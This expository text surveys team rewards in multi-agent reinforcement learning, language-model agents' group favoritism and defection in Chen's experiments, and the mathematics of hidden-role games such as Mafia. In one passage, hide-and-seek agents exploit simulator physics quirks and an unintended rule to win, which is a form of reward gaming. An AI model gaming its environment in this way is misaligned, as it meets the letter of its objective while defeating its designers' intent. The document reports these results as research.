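rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

Berner and colleagues called the weight τ *team spirit*. At 0 each hero keeps its own reward, and at 1 all five share equally.

The token contest between teams of three shows what this weight does to a selfish choice. A member who contributes a token loses 1 point overall, while each of her two teammates gains 1, so the team's average rises by 1/3. Leaving out the effect on the other team, her reward changes by

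−(1 − τ) + τ/3 = −1 + 4τ/3.

| Team spirit | Change in her reward if she contributes | Better choice for her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | Keep |
| 0.3 | −0.60 | Keep |
| 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 0.8 | +0.07 | Contribute |
| 1 | +0.33 | Contribute |

A learning program in her place would learn to free ride below 0.75 and to contribute above it. How it values its teammates' rewards need not change, because the formula changes which choice gives it the higher reward.

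OpenAI Five's reward also subtracted the opposing team's average. A contributed token takes 1 point from each opponent, so this adds 1 to the contributor's reward and brings the total change to 4τ/3. She then loses nothing by contributing when τ is 0 and gains at any higher value, so she has no temptation to free ride in this contest. However, scoring each team only against its rival also removes the reason to make peace, because each player's reward is 0 whether all six keep their tokens (5 − 5) or all six contribute them (3 − 3).

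### Finding out who helped

A shared reward does not show whose action earned it, which researchers call the *credit assignment* problem. Berner and colleagues therefore started τ, the weight on the shared reward, at 0.3 so that each hero could first learn basic skills from clear feedback, and later raised it to 1. In small trials, a weight of 0 worked best at the beginning, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon did better.

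*A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) describes team spirit as central to the system's approach. The evidence for that is limited because Berner and colleagues compared different weights only early in training. They expected full sharing to work best later but didn't test this. They also trained a second version in two months with a weight that never went above 0.8, and it won over 98% of its games against the original, so a very strong team evidently doesn't need full sharing.

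A shared reward can also discourage a slower learner from experimenting. Liu and colleagues describe cases from earlier work in which one teammate learned to play reasonably well first, and the other then stopped experimenting because its mistakes hindered the first and lowered their shared reward. In hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues gave the training software a full view of the arena, which made it easier to work out which actions had earned the reward. Players still acted only on what they could see. Without the full view, and with the same computing budget, players never learned to defend against ramps.

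### Unfamiliar partners, opponents and physics

Players who train together develop conventions that outsiders don't understand. Hui, Yu and colleagues measured this in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025). They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and can give only limited hints. When programs from separate self-play runs played together, they averaged 3.96 points out of a possible 25, although they had all trained by the same method.

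As a remedy, Hui and colleagues built a population from one large network with several small decision modules, and added a training term that pushed the modules to act differently. A program trained with this population averaged 20.77 with partners from other runs of the method, and 15.95 with 40 unfamiliar partners from self-play methods. In the five-player game, the score with unfamiliar partners rose from 6.18 to 11.35 as the population grew from two members to five, hardly changed at eight, and fell to 9.10 at fifteen.

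Hanabi has no opposing team, but the same problem could affect a player who joins a new team in a contest. The capture-the-flag programs had trained with varied partners and could at least play alongside people. A human paired with one program beat a pair of the programs about 5% of the time, while two humans together never did. This suggests some ability to adapt to a human partner, though the program may have won those games mostly through its own skill.

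Trained teams can also lose to unfamiliar opponents. Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional game testers to look for weaknesses in a fixed pair of trained players. After six hours on one complex map, the testers could win consistently. They had mapped the routes the programs usually took, and they talked to each other while avoiding those routes. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, but 29 teams beat it a total of 42 times. About 3,100 of its wins came from games the human team abandoned.

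A team's strong record may depend on which opponents it faced. Among three of Liu and colleagues' soccer teams, A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. A conventional rating based on all their matches put B well above A and predicted that B would beat A 62% of the time.

Training against opponents that never learn leaves an agent with other weaknesses. In Hsing and colleagues' Red-Black Game, the persuasive agent trained on games against fixed scripts, and it kept urging cooperation with a team that always defected. It would probably have lost that habit if it had trained to maximize its own team's score against a rival that was also learning.

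Competition also rewards any tactic that works in the simulator, even if it would make no sense elsewhere. Seekers could ride boxes because the software let players move themselves even when they were off the ground. The last two of the six stages in hide-and-seek therefore depend on a quirk of the simulated physics. Some hiders fled the arena, using boxes as shields.

Unintended tactics can still involve teamwork. In a variant where hiders had to protect food, Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, two hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation time, while a third followed at a distance and then fetched a box to wall the seekers in, leaving its teammates room to get out. This was possible because of a rule the designers had not thought through, not a fault in the physics.

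### When self-play settles on the wrong strategy

More training does not always fix a weak team. Xu and colleagues show why with a team version of rock-paper-scissors. Each of two teammates chooses 0 or 1. Two 0s make rock, two 1s make scissors, and one of each makes paper. (Their written definition swaps paper and scissors, but their argument needs this version.)

Suppose both teams always play scissors. If either player on a team switches to 0 alone, the team plays paper, which loses to scissors. If both switched together, they would play rock and win, but in ordinary self-play each player adjusts only their own policy and treats their teammate as part of the environment. Neither finds a change that helps, so both teams stay at scissors. Adding games against past versions did not help in Xu and colleagues' test. For a related game, they proved that a broad family of self-play methods misses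 the better equilibrium with a probability that approaches 1 as teams grow.

An unexploitable team plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. As in the left-right game, teammates who randomize independently cannot do this, and the most they can guarantee is their team-maxmin value. A saved population avoids this limit if the software draws one complete pair of policies before each game, because the draw gives the teammates shared randomness that the opponents cannot see.

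Xu and colleagues' method, *Fictitious Cross-Play*, trains two sets of policies:

- The main policy plays itself in about 20% of games. In the rest, it plays its own past versions and a population of challengers.
- The challengers train only against past versions of the main policy, which no longer change. Each new challenger starts from scratch or from an early stage of training, so it does not inherit the main policy's habits.

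Against a fixed opponent, teammates have an ordinary cooperative problem, and they are more likely to discover a joint move such as switching to rock. The main policy then has to learn to counter that move, which pushes the policy out of the poor equilibrium.

The difference also showed in a three-against-three battle on a grid. Players trained by ordinary self-play stayed at the edge of the map, since anyone who advanced alone would have to fight three opponents. Players trained by Fictitious Cross-Play waited for an opening and attacked together. Xu and colleagues then trained new opponents to beat each method. These opponents exploited self-play by 28.66 points, self-play with past versions by 21.21 and Fictitious Cross-Play by 10.62. Fictitious Cross-Play was therefore the hardest of the three to exploit, though better-trained opponents might have found more weaknesses. In simulated football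 with eleven players a side, Fictitious Cross-Play won over 94% of its games against two existing systems, but this does not show that it had reached an equilibrium.

### What a shared reward leaves out

Pant and Yu (2026) point out in *Coopetition-Gym v1* that when a team shares an objective, each agent's best policy is also the best for the group, provided the agents coordinate truthfully. A hider that stands idle while its teammates build gains nothing by holding back, so its idleness is a failure to learn rather than free riding.

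The games also lack the other kinds of defection. In hide-and-seek and Dota 2, the two teams' rewards cancel out, so the teams have nothing to gain by cooperating and neither can betray the other. None of the four games lets a player change sides or secretly rewards a player when its team loses. The games can show that players learn to pass, take separate roles and attack together without talking. The soccer experiment's use of false positions also shows how to check whether one player's actions depend on another's.

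Some of the training did put players' interests in conflict with their teammates'. Berner and colleagues briefly gave OpenAI Five a random team spirit in each game, which the heroes could observe, hoping to encourage both selfless and selfish styles of play. This could have shown how much a player helps as the reward it gives up by helping changes, but they were looking for a stronger team and dropped the idea when it did not seem to help. Pant and Yu's platform makes such comparisons easier because researchers can train the same algorithms on private, mixed or fully shared rewards in 20 games. However, these games model partnerships and networks of organizations, not contests between two teams.

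The soccer players who crowded around the ball come closest to defectors, because each earned a reward for approaching it even when the team would have done better with one of them further away. They spread out as the weight on that reward fell across the population. Their later passing shows that players can learn to cooperate once selfish play is rewarded less, but not that they would keep cooperating while it was still highly rewarded.

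## What makes agents loyal and when they leave

Studying loyalty requires players who can choose whom to help and, ideally, a way for them to leave, which the trained teams did not have. Psychologists were studying how people choose whom to help long before language models existed.

### Minimal groups and Robbers Cave

Henri Tajfel wanted to know how little it takes for people to favor their own group (the *in-group*) over another (an *out-group*). According to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, he worked with 64 schoolboys in Bristol, aged 14 and 15, who believed that a test of visual judgment had decided their groups. Each boy divided money between other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups, and could keep none of it. The boys favored their own group, and some accepted less money for their group to widen the gap between the two. According to Tajfel's 1970 Scientific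 American article, *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, merely dividing people into groups is apparently enough to trigger discrimination.

However, the boys could use only the group as a reason to treat two anonymous people differently, and they may have guessed that the researchers expected them to. A boy may also have favored his group because he assumed its members would favor him, which would be self-interest rather than attachment. Favoritism also cost him nothing, since he was giving away the researchers' money.

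Muzafer Sherif created real groups and a real rivalry at summer camps for boys. He ran three camps between 1949 and 1954, the last at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma (*Journey to Robbers Cave*, Behavioral Scientist). *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1954) describes the last camp's three stages. Two groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers, first formed separately. They then competed in contests that only one side could win, and finally faced problems that neither could solve alone. Competition made the groups hostile to each other and more united internally. On a crowded public beach, the boys kept almost entirely to their own group. Working toward shared goals reduced the hostility.

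The staff did much to produce this result. *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) reports that Sherif's assistant O. J. Harvey picked athletic boys because he and Sherif expected them to be more competitive, and that staff inflated one team's scores to increase the rivalry. At the 1953 camp, which Sherif later dismissed as a failure, some staff pulled down a tent, hoping one group would blame the other. A counselor there called the winning team "soft" for congratulating its opponents. Perry also cites the psychologist Michael Billig's point that each camp contained three groups, including the experimenters.

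Harvey told Perry that the staff deliberately let the Eagles win because they feared the boys would want to go home after a loss. Going home was the only way out of the contest, so the experimenters were trying to keep the boys from leaving as well as managing the conflict.

### Labels, history and a personal cost

Chen ran a version of Tajfel's experiment with language-model agents and added a shared history and a personal cost. The core experiment has four steps:

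1. The software puts eight agents into two groups of four with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and gives each agent a handle such as A3.
2. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides 10 points between one member of its own group and one member of the other.
3. Each agent's log records what it gave and received, from whom, and everyone's group. By the end it holds about 30 events.
4. Each agent then makes a series of separate choices about dividing points, with no memory of the other choices in the series. The choices come in matched pairs that differ in only one respect, such as whether the agent can see the group names.

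Favoritism, *F*, is the number of points an agent gives to the in-group candidate minus the number it gives to the out-group candidate. Two differences separate what the group name does from what the ten rounds do:

label effect = *F*(labels, no history) − *F*(no labels, no history)

history effect = *F*(labels and history) − *F*(labels, no history)

In the costless version of the final choices, the agent must give away all 10 points, while in the costly version it may keep any number of them.

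With OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, the label effect in the costless version was 6.23 points, so an agent that would split the points evenly without labels would give about 8.1 to its own side and 1.9 to the other with them. Ten rounds of history added only 0.42 points. In the costly version, the label effect fell to 1.84 and the history effect rose to 3.77. The table compares these figures with those for some of the other 17 models.

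| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| gpt-4o | 3.80 | 1.81 | 1.78 | 2.45 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| gpt-6-astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

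In the version where the agent had no points at stake, part of the label effect came from one sentence in the prompt, which told gpt-4.1-mini that it would receive nothing either way. When Chen deleted that sentence, the share of all-or-nothing splits fell from over half to 25%. When Chen let the agent keep points, such splits disappeared. Chen's interpretation is that the model tends to act out its group membership when it has nothing to lose, and mostly stops when it would have to give up points.

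Part of the shift from label to history comes from scoring favoritism as the gap between what an agent gives its in-group and out-group candidates. An agent that keeps 7 points and gives the other 3 to its in-group candidate scores 3. If a history of generous giving leads it to keep nothing and give that candidate all 10, it scores 10, although the out-group candidate gets nothing in either case. On nearly every model, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points without a history and no more than 2.8 with one, so the history effect measures generosity as well as partiality. But gpt-4.1-mini did become less partial when giving reduced its own points. It kept about four points, and the label produced a gap of about 2.6 out of the six it gave away, compared with 6.2 out of ten when giving did not reduce its own points.

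Chen attributes the small history effects in the costless version to a ceiling, arguing that the label alone already directs nearly every point to the in-group, so history has almost no room to increase favoritism. This explanation fits gpt-5.6-terra but fits gpt-4.1-mini less well, because that model's favoritism could still have risen by more than 3 points.

The history effect in the costly version grew with the number of rounds, though two models reached their maximum after two rounds. It also extended to strangers. When gpt-4.1-mini chose between two newcomers with labels but no record, history added 3.49 points in favor of the one from its own group. When Chen hid the labels and gave familiar candidates new handles, favoritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. Agents that seem to favor their group without seeing labels are therefore probably recognizing individuals.

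These effect sizes depend heavily on how the prompt describes the task. Rewriting the description in plain prose cut gpt-4.1-mini's history effect from 3.77 to −0.10 and gpt-4o's from 2.45 to 0.58. On the nine stronger OpenAI models, the history effect stayed above 2 points under all four wordings, and Chen makes the strong claim about history only for those models. In the costless version, saying "team" instead of "group" raised the label effect to the maximum of 10 on two models, so calling the sides of a game "teams" may itself produce favoritism.

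### What agents have seen their group do

In real societies of agents, the history depends on how they happen to behave. To control the history, Chen replaced the ten rounds with scripts and hid the labels during the final choice. In one script each group favored itself, in another everyone split evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favored the other group. In a fourth, each group favored itself, but the in-group candidate had always been stingy to the agent and the out-group candidate generous. The table gives favoritism in points.

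| Model | Each group favors itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favors the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| gpt-4o | 5.77 | 0.47 | −5.28 | −1.27 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| gpt-6-astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

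Favoritism almost vanished when agents had seen everyone split evenly, and it reversed on all 18 models when agents had seen their own group favor the other side. A fixed preference for the in-group would not produce this reversal, and neither would reciting what the agents had read about Tajfel's experiment, in which human subjects favor their own side.

In the fourth script, eleven of the OpenAI models favored the generous outsider over the stingy insider, while the four smallest still favored the insider. Showing the labels pushed some mid-sized models back toward the group. For example, gpt-4o went from −1.27 to 1.4. An agent's loyalty may therefore depend on whether group membership or the other agent's record is easier to see.

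The scripts also explain why some models had seemed impartial. In societies with a real history, gpt-6-astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, so it never saw anyone take sides. When a script showed it groups that favored themselves, it favored its own group too. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly. Claude Opus 5.5 copied its group's generosity toward the other side but hardly copied favoritism toward its own, so its even splits probably reflect some reluctance to take sides as well as a lack of examples of favoritism.

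### Persecution by one's own side and by the other

To study betrayal, Chen had agents play ten real rounds, then added five made-up rounds to their logs. Chen scripted the persecution in those five rounds, so the results show how agents respond to betrayal but not how often they would commit it.

In one continuation, two named members of the agent's own group targeted it while the rest went along. Agents rated how strongly they identified with each group, and the difference between the two ratings (which can range from −6 to 6) fell by 3 to 9 points. Depending on the model, 58% to 100% of agents said they would leave. Agents on 12 of the 15 OpenAI models also gave far less to group members who had taken no active part in the targeting.

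These agents kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points rather than helping the other group, even when they could give to a neutral third group. The smallest models, by contrast, told Chen they wanted to leave but continued to give to their own group. An experimenter would have missed the first reaction by recording only gifts to the other group, and the second by recording only gifts to the in-group.

In another continuation, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's whole group. This had no consistent effect on favoritism, raising gpt-4o's by 2.4 points and lowering gpt-5.1's by 2.0, although Sherif's results suggest that it should unite the victims. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) varied material threats and threats to values separately in simulated societies of language-model agents, and traced conflict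 to the material threats. Chen's robbed agents also faced a material threat, but favoritism toward one's own group is a different measure from conflict with another group, so both findings could be right.

### Why a third team matters

When there are only two groups, an agent persecuted by the other group can leave its own only by joining its persecutors, and almost no agents said they would. When a neutral third team was available, the share of gpt-4.1-mini agents who said they would leave rose to about 90%, and the share of gpt-4o agents rose from zero to between 23% and 30%. For five other models, including gpt-4.1 and gpt-6-astra, the share stayed at zero.

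Chen then let agents in the three-team version give up 3 of their 10 points to move. Every gpt-4.1 and gpt-6-astra agent did so, although none had said it would leave.

| Situation, with three teams | Agents who paid to leave |
|---|---|
| No persecution | 0% on 13 of 15 models |
| Persecution by the agent's own group | 92–100% on 14 of 15 models |
| Persecution by another group | 100% on gpt-4.1, gpt-4o and gpt-6-astra; 30–72% on the larger GPT-5 models, o3 and o4-mini |

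Of the agents who left because of another group's persecution, 82% to 100% joined the neutral team. Almost no agents accepted the offer to move when there was no persecution, so the offer alone did not cause these departures.

Staying with a team reveals only that it is better than the alternatives. Suppose an agent values staying at *s*, joining its persecutors at *p* and joining a neutral team at *n*, and that moving costs *c*. With two teams, it stays if

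*s* > *p* − *c*,

and with three, it stays only if *s* is also greater than *n* − *c*. Let *s* be 4, *p* be 2, *n* be 9 and *c* be 3. Moving to the persecutors is worth −1, so the agent stays and looks loyal. Moving to the neutral team is worth 6, so the agent leaves when that team exists. Its attachment to its own team is the same in both cases.

A two-team experiment cannot distinguish an agent that wants to stay from one with nowhere better to go. Adding a third team is a simple remedy. Chen's evidence for this is somewhat incomplete, because agents could pay to leave only when there were three teams. The comparison between two and three teams therefore rests on what agents said, which was a poor guide to what they did.

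### Invitations and free moves

Agents who had not been persecuted sometimes still left when another team invited them. In the three-team version, 24% to 80% of them left when the third team had a standing invitation, compared with 1% to 7% without one.

Chen also tested whether wealth attracts agents. Three groups of four started with very different numbers of points, which everyone could see, and after ten rounds each agent could change groups for free. Across 2,304 such offers, agents on eight of the 15 models accepted none, and agents on six others accepted at most 10%. Agents on some models switched much more often when the richest other group invited them. Every gpt-4o-mini agent and 93% of gpt-4o agents accepted the invitation, but at most 3% did on six stronger models and at most 2% on the Claude models.

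Chen concludes that a formed group "is not for sale," but the experiment did not really offer agents a reward for leaving. Agents who moved kept the wealth they already had, so joining a rich group did not make them rich. Moving could even have left them worse off, because rich agents kept more for themselves, and poor groups gained more points than rich ones over the ten rounds on 11 of the 15 models. Poor agents explained their refusals to move by saying that their group had treated them well, which was often true. A better test would offer agents a payment for leaving and raise it until they accepted.

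To see what happens after a move, Chen wrote continuations in which the agent had changed groups. On 14 of the 15 models, the agent then favored a stranger with its new label over one with its old label. The models differed in how they treated former groupmates. Some, including o3 and gpt-6-astra, kept giving to those who had been good to them. Others, including gpt-5.6-terra, switched entirely to the new group, though gpt-5.6-terra agents mostly still said they preferred the old one. No agents punished deserters, but the stronger models favored established members over newcomers, giving the established member about 9 points and the newcomer about 1 when dividing 10.

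### Repairing a betrayal

Chen had two members of the agent's own group persecute it for five rounds, then tried four endings. In these, nothing further happened, the persecutors apologized, they gave back the points they had taken, or the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. The table gives the results for gpt-5.6-terra.

| What followed the betrayal | Identification right after the betrayal | Identification 15 rounds later | Favoritism 15 rounds later |
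|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.5 | −1.3 | 2.3 |
| Apology | −1.3 | −0.1 | 6.1 |
| Restitution | −1.3 | +0.3 | 6.9 |
| Public reprimand | −1.2 | +1.6 | 9.3 |

A reprimand did the most to restore the victim's trust in the group on 14 of the 15 models, and time alone did almost nothing. On the stronger models, the victim trusted the group again, but whichever remedy Chen used, it still gave the persecutors about zero points at the end.

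Chen takes the reprimand's success as evidence that agents conform to what the group signals it approves of. But an agent with no interest in norms could respond the same way, because a reprimand shows the victim how the rest of the group is likely to treat it from now on, while an apology or a refund comes only from two members it has already given up on. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could have a neutral team issue the reprimand, or have the rest of the group resume giving the victim points without condemning anyone.

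### Conformity, habit or identity

Chen concludes that these agents copy the behavior they have observed, use labels to extend it to strangers, and make exceptions for individuals whose records they can track, all without having acquired a group identity. The reversals under scripted histories are strong evidence against a built-in loyalty to the in-group.

They are weaker evidence for conformity. When each group favors itself, an agent's groupmates have also been kind to it, so an agent that returns favors would behave much like one that copies. Chen's remaining two scripts showed each agent either only its own past choices or only everyone else's. gpt-4.1-mini favored its group by 5.07 points when it saw only its own choices, compared with 4.21 when it saw only everyone else's. In the first case it was continuing its own pattern, since it could not see any favors to return or groupmates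 to copy. By contrast, gpt-6-astra scored 0.23 with its own record and 4.96 with everyone else's, which is much closer to conformity in the ordinary sense. "Conformity" thus covers at least two different tendencies, and their strength varies between models.

Identity could also determine whom an agent copies, but none of the scripts tested whether agents follow their own group's example more readily than the other group's. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes conformity that depends on identity. If that holds in games like Chen's, conformity and identity are not competing explanations. The label effect of about 2 points that remains on most models when giving has a cost needs an explanation other than copying, because those agents had seen no behavior to copy.

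Chen tested the account on events it was not designed to explain. When a group member cheated in a tournament, agents gave that member about zero points on 14 of 15 models, but treated the rest of the group much as before. Nearly all agents would give up a point to disavow the cheater, but if the group excused the cheating, the share who did so fell to 44% on gpt-4.1 and 8% on o3, as one would expect of conformists. Chen also expected that a winner who shared the prize with the group would make agents more generous to the whole group, but it improved only their treatment of the winner. Chen suggests, plausibly but after the fact, that agents infer a norm from repeated behavior and not from a single act.

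### Other studies of group bias in agents

Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, put 20 agents into two groups with the invented names Kappa and Tilon. On each of 500 turns, one agent was randomly paired with another and chose one of six actions, such as complimenting the other agent, cooperating, criticizing or staying neutral. Fixed rules turned these actions into trust scores between 0 and 1, which the agents could see. In tests of six small open models, trust scores were equal for both groups when the other agent's group label was hidden, but 0.014 to 0.100 higher for the in-group when the label was visible.

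The bias was in who received compliments. In one pair of consecutive turns, a Kappa agent with a trust score of 0.50 for both partners gave a neutral greeting to a Tilon and a compliment to another Kappa. Criticism and gossip did not become more common when labels were visible, so an observer who only counted each type of action would have missed the bias. People in the two-pool experiment by Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv behaved somewhat similarly, helping their own team without paying to harm the other.

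Lee's rules amplify small differences. A compliment raises both agents' trust in each other by 0.15, while a neutral response changes nothing. Lee estimates from a simulation that each percentage point of extra kindness toward the in-group adds about 0.012 to the trust gap after 500 turns, but this estimate fits the models poorly. Llama-3.1-8B complimented its own group 11.9 percentage points more often, which would predict a gap of about 0.14. The actual gap was 0.033. Lee's own check looks closer because it uses 5.3 points, from a different condition in which agents had a limited budget for cooperation.

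Lee's results show that visible labels make a difference, but they don't separate the label's contribution to the bias from that of the history that builds up afterward. That history was short, because with 500 turns and 190 possible pairs, each pair met fewer than three times on average. Agents also gave up nothing by complimenting each other. When Lee limited cooperation and offers of alliance to two in every ten of an agent's own turns, the average trust gap was smaller on all six models. This is consistent with Chen's finding that the label effect shrinks when agents have to give up their own points, although limiting how often agents can cooperate is not the same as making them give up points.

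Language models also show group bias in plain text. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are" and found patterns similar to those in people. Tech Policy Press' *New research finds large language models exhibit social identity bias* reports that in real conversations, the models' sentences about in-groups were 80% more likely to be positive, and those about out-groups were 57% more likely to be negative. An agent gives up nothing by writing such sentences, so they resemble Chen's costless choices and may reveal little about what it would give up for its group.

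Agents can also acquire group bias without reading any human text. In *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, programs trained by reinforcement learning came to favor others of one color because they had more experience with that color and associated it with reward. Enough good experiences with the other color removed the bias, but unlearning it took longer than learning it. This supports Chen's emphasis on history. However, history changes the policy of these programs, while Chen's agents read their history in a prompt and might behave quite differently if someone deleted it.

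*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of agents that exchange opinions and trust those who agree with them. Even with no group bias, the agents can still split into two camps unrelated to their group labels. Biased agents add an amount *b* to their perceived agreement with members of their own group and subtract it for outsiders. When *b* is large and enough agents are biased, trust follows the labels regardless of anyone's opinion. The same modest bias could therefore have quite different effects depending on how many agents share it.

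Researchers sometimes use "tribalism" to describe behavior that doesn't involve loyalty. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) uses "tribes" to mean clusters of agents with similar habits in a game about sharing a limited resource. The researchers identified the clusters afterward, and the agents had no groups, labels or option to leave.

### Leaving a team that is trying to win

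In Chen's core task, agents share points and no team wins. When an agent leaves, its old group loses little except that agent's future gifts. In a contest, switching teams weakens one side and strengthens the other. In the token contest between teams of three, each player ends with 3 points if all six pay. If one member of team A joins team B and keeps paying, team B has four payers against two, so its members get 5 points each and the two who remain in A get 1 each.

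With *a* payers on the old team and *b* on the new one before the move, a player who switches and continues to pay gains

2(*b* − *a*) + 2 points per round.

| Payers before the move (old team, new team) | Gain for the player who switches |
|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 2 |
| 2, 4 | 6 |
| 1, 5 | 10 |

If an agent loses 3 points for switching teams, as in Chen's experiment, the first to leave has no net gain after one round but does after two. Everyone who leaves after that gains immediately. One defector can therefore start a rush to the stronger team, so the remaining members have good reason to stop the first from leaving. Chen's agents never punished deserters, but they had lost very little from desertion.

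## Teams with hidden opponents inside

A team can adjust when a member openly switches sides, but it may never notice a hidden opponent. In games with hidden opponents, a small team whose members know who their teammates are faces a larger team whose members know only their own roles. The best known is Mafia, which Dimitry Davidoff created in 1986 and many people play as Werewolf.

| Game | How the hidden team does damage | How the majority can win |
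|---|---|---|
| Mafia, Werewolf | Removes a player each night | Vote out every hidden opponent |
| Avalon | Joins missions and makes them fail | Complete three of five missions, and keep the identity of its informed member, Merlin, secret |
| Among Us | Kills players when nobody is watching | Vote out every hidden opponent, or finish a list of jobs |

### One round of Mafia

Without special roles, a round of Mafia has three steps:

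1. During the day, everyone still in the game talks openly. The hidden opponents join in and pretend to be ordinary members.
2. All players vote, and the one with the most votes leaves. The others then learn which side that player was on.
3. At night, the hidden team privately chooses an ordinary member to remove.

The majority wins when no hidden opponents remain. The hidden team wins when the ordinary members no longer outnumber it.

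Suppose there are five players, one of them a hidden opponent, and the group votes someone out at random. It catches the opponent with probability 1/5. If it misses, the vote has removed one ordinary member and the night removes another, which leaves three players. The second vote then catches the opponent with probability 1/3. After a second miss only one ordinary member is left, and the hidden opponent wins. The majority's chance of winning is therefore

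1/5 + (4/5)(1/3) = 7/15, or about 47%.

Adding an ordinary member can make things worse for the majority:

| Players, including one hidden opponent | Votes the group can hold | Majority's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 2 | 47% |
| 6 | 2 | 38% |
| 7 | 3 | 54% |

A group of six gets the same two votes as a group of five but has one more suspect. Brand's *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (2026) shows that an even-numbered group should skip its first vote if the rules allow it. The night then reduces the group to five, and the majority's chance goes back up to 47%.

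Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) proved in *Mafia* that when nobody has special information, the majority can do no better than vote at random, ignoring everything the players say. Hidden opponents can follow any plan the group adopts exactly as ordinary members would, so nothing they say or do gives them away. A five-player group that wins more than 7/15 of its games without special roles is therefore benefiting from its opponents' mistakes.

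The group needs a way to randomize that the hidden team cannot rig. Braverman and colleagues have everyone announce a number at the same moment. The players add the numbers, divide the sum by the number of players, and use the remainder to pick who leaves. The result is random as long as at least one player honestly chooses a number at random.

### How large a hidden team makes the game fair

Braverman and colleagues found that in a group of *R* players, the two sides have comparable chances of winning when the hidden team's size is of the order of √*R*. In their simulations, the chances were even with about 0.643√*R* hidden opponents, or roughly 6 among 100 players and 64 among 10,000.

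The square root comes from a quantity that stays the same on average. Let *M* be the number of hidden opponents. Each round removes two players, and a random vote catches a hidden opponent with probability *M*/*R*. The average value of *M*(*M* − 1)/*R* after one round is then

(*M*/*R*) × (*M* − 1)(*M* − 2)/(*R* − 2) + (1 − *M*/*R*) × *M*(*M* − 1)/(*R* − 2) = *M*(*M* − 1)/*R*,

the same as before the round. If the hidden team came to make up half of a group that was still large, this quantity would be large too. When *M* is far below √*R*, the quantity starts close to zero, so that outcome must be rare.

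The hidden team is strong partly because it acts more often, joining the vote and also acting alone at night. *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) proved a conjecture from *Mafia* about groups that vote less often. If the majority votes in only one round out of three, for example, a hidden team on the order of the cube root of *R* is enough for an even game.

Adding a single detective, who privately learns one player's side each night, means that the hidden team needs a fixed share of all the players to have a comparable chance, however large the group. Braverman and colleagues found that the detective helps most by identifying innocent players, because a detective rarely lives long enough to expose a large hidden team. In their strategy, the detective secretly sends the cleared players a list of their names, then asks the group to vote the detective out, which proves that the list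 is genuine. The cleared players can then coordinate their votes in secret, much as the hidden team does at night.

With five players, a detective raises the majority's chance of winning from 47% to 83% under Brand's optimal strategies. To win, the hidden opponent has to survive the first vote (probability 3/4, because the group knows how to avoid voting out its detective), happen to remove the detective that night (1/3), and survive the second vote (2/3), which gives it a 1/6 chance overall. If the detective survives the night, only two other players remain, and inspecting either one exposes the opponent.

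The group has to keep its detective from being voted out, but it can't learn who the detective is, since the hidden opponent would learn it too. In Brand's solution, the players pool encrypted messages without revealing who sent which. The detective's message contains a random ordering of everyone else, and the group uncovers one name at a time and votes that player out. If the hidden opponent poses as the detective, the others know that one of two players is lying, and a group of five has enough votes to remove both.

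### Equilibrium when nobody knows their teammates

*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the team-maxmin equilibrium, which maximizes a team's worst-case result, to teams whose members don't know who is on their side. It treats each player as having two possible versions, one loyal and one a hidden opponent, that act under the same name. The loyal versions commit as a team to a joint plan, and the hidden opponents choose the best response to it. A Nash equilibrium would be too weak a standard here, as it was in the left-right game.

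The loyal team has to commit to its strategy first. If the hidden team committed first, the loyal players could agree on a long password that their opponents had not planned for, and all announce it at the same moment. Anyone who got it wrong would be a hidden opponent, so the game would be decided at the start.

A much smaller piece of shared information can have the same effect. In an example from Carminati and colleagues, two loyal players and one hidden opponent elect one player, whose side wins the game. The hidden opponent can pose as loyal, so the loyal side wins at most 2/3 of the time. If the two loyal role cards carry different marks, A and B, the loyal side always wins. Everyone announces a mark, and the group elects the player whose mark nobody else announced. That player must be loyal because the hidden opponent can copy only one of the two marks.

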